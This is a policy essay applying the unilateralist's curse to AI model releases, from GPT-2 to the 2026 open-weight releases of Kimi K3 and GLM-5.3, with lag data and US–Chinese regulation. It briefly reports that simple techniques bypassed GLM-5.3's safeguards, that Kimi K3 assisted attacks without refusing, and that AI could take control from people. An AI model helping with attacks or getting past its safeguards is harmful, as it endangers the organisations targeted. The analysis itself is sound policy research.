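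Google was giving away computing power, so the cost of training did less to limit how many groups could build a model like GPT-2. Leahy and the Brown students got it free, and the Grover and Salesforce teams thanked Google for help with computing. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work that ran on its own chips, which compete with NVIDIA's. After Leahy attracted attention, Google's team asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. The students used about $500,000 worth of computing, most of it on experiments that did not improve on their first attempt. They estimated that a single training run cost about $50,000, and Gokaslan thought a patient person could do one for under $10,000.

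OpenAI's restraint probably led to some of the copying. The company named only four outside research groups as partners for studying the larger versions. The Washington researchers built Grover after finding the access OpenAI offered them too limited, and the Brown students had originally wanted only to study GPT-2. In *Import AI 375*, a retrospective in his newsletter, Clark (2024) suspects that there would have been fewer copies if OpenAI had published the model, because fewer people would have wanted to prove the company wrong. Nobody can check this, but the 2016 model doesn't account for such an effect because it takes the number of agents as fixed. Here, one agent's decision to hold back gave others a reason to acquire the capability.

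OpenAI had an easier time withholding GPT-3 in 2020. Training it took more than a hundred times as much computing as training GPT-2, and copies took much longer to appear. The company also offered hosted access, which let many more outside researchers study the model. The contrast suggests that the expense of copying GPT-3 protected it more than any agreement among researchers could have.

### The delay and the harm

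Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates that a malicious actor would have had to wait about four to seven months to download a model similar to the full GPT-2. The Brown copy appeared 189 days after the announcement, so OpenAI's last 75 days of withholding can have achieved little. In November OpenAI wrote that, although others had released larger models, it had kept to its original plan to give the field a complete test case. A senior employee admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision to release.

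How much those months mattered depends on how much harm the model could do, and there is little sign that it did much. OpenAI reported in 2019 that the machine-written disinformation it feared had not yet appeared on public platforms. Five years later, Clark wrote that every misuse OpenAI predicted had happened, but mostly much later, with much better systems, and with smaller effects than he had expected. OpenAI had not listed the most disruptive use, which was filling the internet with low-grade text to make money. Clark thinks that he and his colleagues went wrong by imagining what a laboratory as skilled as their own would do with the model. Widespread misuse came only once there were products that anybody could use. He also regrets that OpenAI ran too few experiments to back up its warnings. More evidence might have persuaded some of the groups that doubted the danger, since even a private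 conversation had partly persuaded Leahy.

The case therefore confirms that one laboratory's restraint does not bind the others, but it does not show that those who published were wrong. Publication itself is hardly evidence either way, because with ten naive agents the chance that at least one publishes is 98% if the release is mildly harmful (a value of −0.5) and almost 100% if it is mildly beneficial (+0.5). The lack of visible harm does not prove that the release was good either, because machine-written propaganda can go unnoticed. The true value was most likely close to zero, in which case publication was almost inevitable and did not matter very much.

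Even perfect coordination would have kept GPT-2 scarce for only a few years. Clark estimated, with deliberately cautious figures, that training it cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. By January 2026 a programmer could train a better model in about three hours for $73.

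## Open releases by many laboratories in 2025 and 2026

GPT-2 was a single case, but in 2025 and 2026 companies in the United States and China released a series of open models that were only months behind the best closed ones. The unilateralist's curse would produce this pattern, but so would open release being beneficial or merely profitable. Stronger evidence of the curse would be a laboratory releasing a capability that its peers had withheld as too dangerous.

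### DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss and Kimi K3

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* why open release suits a Chinese start-up. The attention helps the company attract investors and staff. Open release also lets users run the model on their own hardware, which helps because the company has too few advanced chips to serve many users while training its next model.

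Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it fine-tuned the model for dangerous work in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It concluded that even this version fell short of the danger threshold in its safety policy.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up backed by Alibaba, offered hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. According to *China* (2026), a briefing by the risk consultancy AKE Group, several general benchmarks placed it behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But in a joint evaluation of its hacking ability by British and American government institutes, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than earlier open models but far worse than the leading American ones. It also helped with attacks without refusing. With 2.8 trillion parameters, however, it is too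 large for most people to run. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

None of these releases clearly fits the curse. In each case, rivals already sold hosted access to models at least as capable. Those rivals may have thought such weights too dangerous to publish, but they also had commercial reasons to keep them private.

### GLM-5.3

Anthropic gave a clearer signal of concern when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic never publishes its models' weights, but this time it also withheld hosted access from the general public. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish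 by itself, and that Anthropic expected other models to follow. The company therefore gave the model to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Withholding access is better evidence of real concern than keeping weights private, because it costs the company sales.

On 14 August the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company's description, *GLM-5.3*, reports that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" in the later stages of training. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights for two weeks while it tested its safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Z.ai then published the weights. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, which means many more people can run it.

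Z.ai knew that others disagreed. The Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen write that it presented the launch as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have such tools too. On 17 August, while the weights were still private, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open models with hacking skills near the state of the art. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports this warning and also notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register to use their most capable hacking models. Among the releases of these two years, this one matches the curse most closely, because Z.ai published a dangerous capability that the other two laboratories had restricted, despite their objections.

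GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed similarly on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56.

It is harder to establish whether the release was a mistake. Fasano and colleagues, who work for a competitor of Z.ai, judge that it significantly increased what malicious actors can do. They also found that simple techniques bypassed its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. This second finding matters less than it appears to, because people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards however robust they are, as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) noted about the previous version.

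Z.ai credits its models with finding more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in after hosted models had refused, which gave Z.ai's argument some support. But Axios cites researchers who found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. None of this evidence measures the net effect. Z.ai and Anthropic largely agreed about what GLM-5.3 could do but disagreed about whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. The 2016 model assumes this kind of honest disagreement, although Z.ai also wanted to win customers.

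### How long one laboratory's restraint lasts

When a laboratory withholds a capability that others will eventually publish, it delays public access to it. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured this delay in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The institute tested two leading Chinese open models, found the earlier closed models that performed about equally well, and counted the months between their release dates.

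One set of tests had 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from problems for technically minded novices to ones for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. In the other set, each model had to plan and carry out a whole attack on a simulated computer network by itself. An attack on one of these, a corporate network of about twenty machines, requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table gives the results, followed by CAISI's later estimate for GLM-5.3.

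| Open model | Test | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI's combined benchmarks | US frontier | About 4 months |

The institute's internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The newer open models were also cheaper to run. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

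AISI regards the network results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks, and the networks lacked the active defenders and alarms of a well-protected company. It made no special effort to get the best from the open models, so it may have underrated them slightly. It tested only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different. It also warned that open models might not repeat the unusually large jump that closed models had made in April, but GLM-5.3 came close to doing so within weeks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the gap in general capability at four to eight months.

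Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview gave defenders 143 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 became public, less time than passed between the announcement of GPT-2 and the Brown students' copy. Suppose the average defender needs six months to find and repair the flaws that a new model exposes, and defenders finish at a constant rate, as in Commey's model. Then 81% of them will have finished after ten months, 69% after seven months, and only 49% after four months. If the average defender needs two years, 15% will have finished after four months. One laboratory's restraint therefore loses much of its benefit as the gap narrows, and slow defenders get little from it however long the gap is.

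Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks that if closed models lead open ones by about six months, that is enough to limit one danger of open weights, which is that an AI system takes control from people. If closed models turn out to be safe and open ones do not, people will have six months to prepare with the better closed models, which will still be ahead afterwards. He also points out that having a model's weights does not enable someone to build a better one. In 2016, when OpenAI first planned to be open, he feared that anyone with a published system could become a leading laboratory.

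The argument depends on closed models keeping their lead and being safe, which Alexander concedes nobody yet knows how to ensure. He describes the lead as stable for several years, but the institute's figures show it shrinking in hacking. A six-month lead may also be too short where defences are slow to develop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

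### How the laboratories would vote

The 2016 paper suggests that an actor who cannot consult the others should imagine a vote among them. In July 2026 many companies publicly stated their positions on open models. Kimi K3 had alarmed Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs).

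Microsoft organized the industry's open letter in response, and NVIDIA also published it as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) dates it to 24 July and reports 235 signatories. The letter warns that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. It says open models let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. It also concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of them. Google and OpenAI signed after initially abstaining, but Anthropic did not sign.

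Amodei replied three days later on Anthropic's website. He wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights, and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory tests for hacking, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He rejected the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers, and said testing should decide such questions. Critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to defend its business.

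A laboratory that used the letter to predict its peers' votes would expect a majority to favor openness, and the principle of conformity would then permit most open releases. But people who support open weights in general may still oppose the release of a particular model. OpenAI signed the letter in July, and in August its president warned against open models with advanced hacking skills. Anthropic refused to sign, but Amodei's reply implies that the company would approve of many open releases. A useful vote would have to be about a specific model and take place after tests of what that model can do.

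The result would also depend on who could vote, a question Bostrom and colleagues raised but left open. Most of the letter's 235 signatories cannot build a frontier model, and many sell or use open ones. Two of the three laboratories discussed above favoured restriction, although both earn their money from closed models. This is the opposite of what Bostrom and colleagues expected in 2016, which was that a vote limited to those able to act would favour action too much. Neither group includes the hospitals and other organizations that would suffer the attacks or use the models to prevent them.

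### From laboratories to governments

Governments could take the release decision away from laboratories. Bostrom and colleagues warned that if each laboratory followed only its own country's law, the most permissive country would decide for everyone. Government control would still be an improvement if it reduced the number of independent decisions. In their model, with a true value of −1, ten naive laboratories have an 82% chance of producing a wrongful release. The chance falls to 29% if two governments decide instead, each controlling all the laboratories in its country and judging no better than a laboratory would.

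The United States and China matter most at present. The strictest American measure so far applied to closed models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department required a licence for giving any foreigner access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers for a time. No such order could switch off copies of the open-weight model GLM-5.3. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. Amodei prefers to restrict the supply of advanced chips, because he thinks Chinese laboratories cannot overtake American ones without them.

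American officials have also considered measures against Chinese models that are already public. An article in Lawfare mentions a proposal to make companies liable for hosting them, and quotes the Treasury Secretary saying that sanctions are "on the table". Such measures could keep the models out of American businesses, but attackers would still have the weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* opposes a ban on open models but supports requiring their developers to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

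China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider those models an unacceptable risk. Officials also had strategic reasons to allow the releases. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, open release lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, which partly makes up for American limits on chip sales. To the extent that China permits releases for national advantage, it is engaging in ordinary rivalry, and a better estimate of the common good would not change its policy. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could change it.

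Chinese policy may already be changing. Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). On 16 October the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding software flaws with AI. In a later article, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS describes the draft as a possible shift away from China's long support for open models.

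China's draft export controls would still allow some open releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they would not cover technology that is already public, so GLM-5.3 would remain available. They would also exempt hosted access and simplify licensing for open-source exports. This suggests that a company might need permission to publish a new model with restricted capabilities, but much depends on the final rules and how readily officials grant licences. Export controls also serve the interests of the country that imposes them. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of core technology from models trained on sensitive national data, which would protect state secrets whether or not a release would harm anyone else.

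The proposal weakens the argument that the United States cannot risk regulating AI because China will not, which another Lawfare article calls a fallacy. If both governments fear attacks by criminals using open models, each has a reason to restrict the most dangerous models whatever the other does, and a stronger reason if the other restricts them too.

In September 2026, the two countries also set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, AsiaOne reports. These could provide some of the information-sharing that the 2016 paper recommends first, but neither commits them to deciding jointly about releases. Amodei argues that safety tests would have to be global to be effective, and so would need China's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because China would benefit too.
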